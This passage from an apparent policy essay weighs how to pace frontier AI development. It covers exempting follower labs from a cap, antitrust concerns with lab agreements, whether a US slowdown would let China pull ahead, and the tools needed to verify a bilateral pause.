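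Legislators could avoid much of this by applying the cap only to companies near the frontier. If AI systems are levels on a single scale, a follower that stays below the frontier adds little danger by catching up, so there's no need to slow it down. *AI 2040* goes further and makes catching up part of the plan. Fist and colleagues likewise want any policy to avoid concentrating power in a few companies or putting careful labs at a disadvantage. If companies are building separate, rival systems, exempting followers is riskier because a follower might be the reckless company.

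An agreement among the companies themselves raises an antitrust problem. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' joint payoff, so a cartel would choose the same rule. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny used a headline in *Možná je nutné začít brzdit rozvoj umělé inteligence* to ask whether a cartel can save humanity. Gan suggests treating standards for research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

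OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have already begun working together on safety. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI's Chris Lehane argues collective safety matters more than first getting an antitrust exemption. A proposal in the defence bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, but it wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down. A government that sets the pace itself avoids the antitrust problem, which is a good reason to prefer a law to a private deal.

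### Would pacing favour China?

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China may get to advanced AI first. For someone who sees the race as one between separate AI systems and distrusts the Chinese government, this could outweigh everything a slowdown achieves. Someone who sees it as progress along a single capability scale objects instead that AI still reaches the dangerous level.

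Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is true, but whether China would still pull ahead depends on the size of the effect. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, the lag Gan assumes for a foreign follower, and an American cap delays American companies by a year. If the cap didn't slow Chinese developers, they would finish six months ahead. They would still finish first unless having weaker American models to copy delayed them by at least six months. A follower relying heavily on distillation could plausibly be delayed that much. A developer with strong research of its own might be delayed much less, especially as it came close to the frontier and had little left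 to copy.

Rendall and colleagues also reply that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win. But China's intentions might change if a pause gave it a chance to get there first.

An agreement that bound both countries would answer the objection better than a slowdown in one, but it faces practical obstacles. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira that a formal treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist today. He expects the two presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster with a large death toll.

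Governments could develop that technology before such a disaster. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a consortium to build verification tools, public test sites for the hardware and a data centre designed so that outsiders can check everything it does. Auditing American companies' compute reports would give inspectors practice with cooperative subjects. Inspecting a rival's data centres is much harder because the rival has reason to hide some of them.
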